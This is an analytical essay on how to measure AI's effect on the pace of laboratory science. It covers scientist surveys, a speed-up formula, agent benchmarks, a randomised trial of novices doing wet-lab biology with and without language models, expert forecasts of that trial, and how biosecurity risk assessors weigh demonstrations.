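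Failed attempts don't weaken a mathematical result verified by a proof checker, since the checker rejects every wrong proof. The A-Lab dispute was different because no quick test could establish what was in each crucible, and some of the hardest cases are still unresolved after three years.

Zitnik explains how quick, easy checking also improves the systems. In mathematics and the search for better computer programs, software can propose huge numbers of candidates, score each one almost at once and build on the best. Such methods have improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, feedback is sparse, late and noisy, and each test gives only part of the answer. A system must therefore keep track of its reasoning for days or months while it waits for results. She imagines AI that continuously reviews hypotheses and records which results bear on each one, while scientists choose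 the experiments to pursue.

A large survey suggests that testing is already holding researchers back. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving almost seven hours a week with AI. About 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

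Checking AI output also uses up part of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu's finding that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. They also estimated their own savings. Google sells AI tools, so it has a reason to exaggerate the hours saved but little reason to exaggerate the bottleneck, which makes the bottleneck finding more credible.

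Simple arithmetic shows why a slow stage matters so much. If physical testing takes a share *b* of a project's time, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{b+\frac{1-b}{s}}$$

Suppose that testing takes 60% of a project's time. If AI does the other 40% ten times faster, the project takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6. Even if AI did that work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.7. But if the AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the project would take 34% as long, a speed-up of almost three. In bench science, good judgement about which experiments to run therefore saves more time than faster reading or writing.

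Current AI agents are still weak at deciding what a laboratory should do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, gave agents the information available at the time, and asked them what to do next. Each answer was marked against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The top scorers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. This doesn't mean that they were wrong most of the time, because the laboratory's choice wasn't necessarily the best one and the researchers had made tasks harder if a test system passed them easily. More importantly, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. If they lack only what a hint provides, this weakness could disappear quickly.

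Engineers may also find ways to speed up testing. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. More funding could overcome the expense sooner than the technical limits.

### Evidence that does measure pace

Measuring pace requires results on the same task from at least two dates. AISI has these because it has given successive models the same private questions since 2023. On its open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience score about 38%. Models from 2022 scored about 23%, and the best models of 2025 scored about 61%. AISI usually runs each task ten times per model, so one lucky answer has little effect.

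Fixed tests become less useful for comparing models as the models improve, however. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains were concentrated in the hardest tasks. An average over the whole test would hide those gains and make progress appear to slow just when models were learning to do something new.

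A benchmark's questions also have to resemble laboratory work. OpenAI's researchers argue that benchmarks built from images in published papers may be too tidy, since scientists choose those images for their clarity. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. Giving the same tasks to later models would measure the pace of progress, and the results would be more convincing if outside testers ran them.

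Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists in the study were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Their optimism is informed by daily use, but it isn't a measurement of how much faster discovery has become.

Even a good benchmark measures the model alone. To find out what difference a model makes to people in a laboratory, researchers need a controlled trial in which they randomly assign who gets to use it.

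### A trial with 153 novices

The largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks, from handling a pipette to growing cells, that together modelled laboratory work with viruses. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

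The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasts with the results.

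| Completed all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions. They overestimated how well the novices would do even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the basics are.

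Language models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single language model.

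So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for novices in mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

Tests on computers gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the lab trial's notebooks and chat records. It identifies a cause for the gap between the computer tests and the lab trial other than the obvious one,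 that hands-on skill is hard to learn from text.

One of the core tasks began with a planning step that needed only a computer. In the trial's records, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have planned correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that just 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench to as much as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and the team found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The people who planned correctly may have been more able overall, so 41% is probably too high for an average novice. Still, hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and a repeat with current models could well show a larger benefit. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry's forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

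The trial doesn't measure how much AI helps trained scientists, or teams of them. It also doesn't test finding materials, setting up a laboratory or joining the separate steps into one project, which the organisers either did for the participants or omitted. The participants had no robots. A cloud laboratory that carries out a model's instructions would remove much of the manual work that the novices found hard, so the trial can't show how fast laboratories are becoming autonomous.

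The best way to measure pace with this trial would be to repeat it. One of the people who ran the trial writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that it cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so he proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker benchmarks in between. He also warns that trials may underestimate real-world ability, because people need time to learn how to use a new model and 40% of the AI group never showed the model a picture of their work.

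### How assessments of misuse risk use demonstrations

Governments and institutes that assess the risk of biological and chemical weapons have to judge how much the abilities shown in a laboratory demonstration would help people who intend harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites AI "co-scientists" that have rediscovered scientific findings and agents that can operate laboratory equipment, but it concludes overall that there is "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the risk. This is a reasonable use of demonstrations, because they show that certain abilities exist but not who could use them or how reliably.

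*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) draws a firmer conclusion from examples, arguing that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The later trial doesn't refute this, because its participants were paid novices with limited time rather than motivated users. But examples of good guidance can't show how many people would succeed by following it, and the trial suggests that in mid-2025 the number was small.

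AISI's report mentions internal studies in which novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a published success rate or comparison group, readers can't tell how much the model contributed. Keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder, which could explain the link between use and success. In the randomised trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at growing cells.

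Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, took a more proportionate approach. They tested seven AI agents on specialised biology software and found that the agents could take the first steps in using it. They concluded that this might lower the expertise a person needs. Because the result was limited, they called for targeted tests of the agents' ability to design things instead of estimating the threat.

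If assessors read too much into demonstrations, much of the harm falls on legitimate scientists. Companies may withhold useful abilities from them, and filters may block ordinary questions about biology. Axios, for example, mentioned Claude's successful protein designs in an article about AI and bioweapons. Claude was given a very long prompt, and people ordered and handled the tests, so the designs are weak evidence about what a novice could do. Assessors who treat them as strong evidence may also focus on novices with chatbots and neglect trained people, for whom the same tool could be more useful.

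Reading too little into demonstrations could do far more harm than reading too much into them, because an outbreak can't be undone. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to stop would-be attackers. The 2025 trial may have encouraged this reliance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction was reasonable for the models in the trial, but those models were already old when the results came out, and later evidence suggests that the models' mistakes partly explain the low success rate.

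The METR post treats developing safeguards and switching them on as separate decisions. Development takes months, so a company that waits for conclusive evidence will be late, and nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it. A demonstration that raises the estimate of a dangerous ability from 20% to 27% may therefore be enough to justify building safeguards and paying for a controlled trial. Restrictions that block many legitimate researchers need stronger evidence, at least where a company can still tighten access later.

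Assessors can also decide in advance what a trial result would mean. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. An agency could announce before the trial begins that a result of that size would trigger stricter safeguards.
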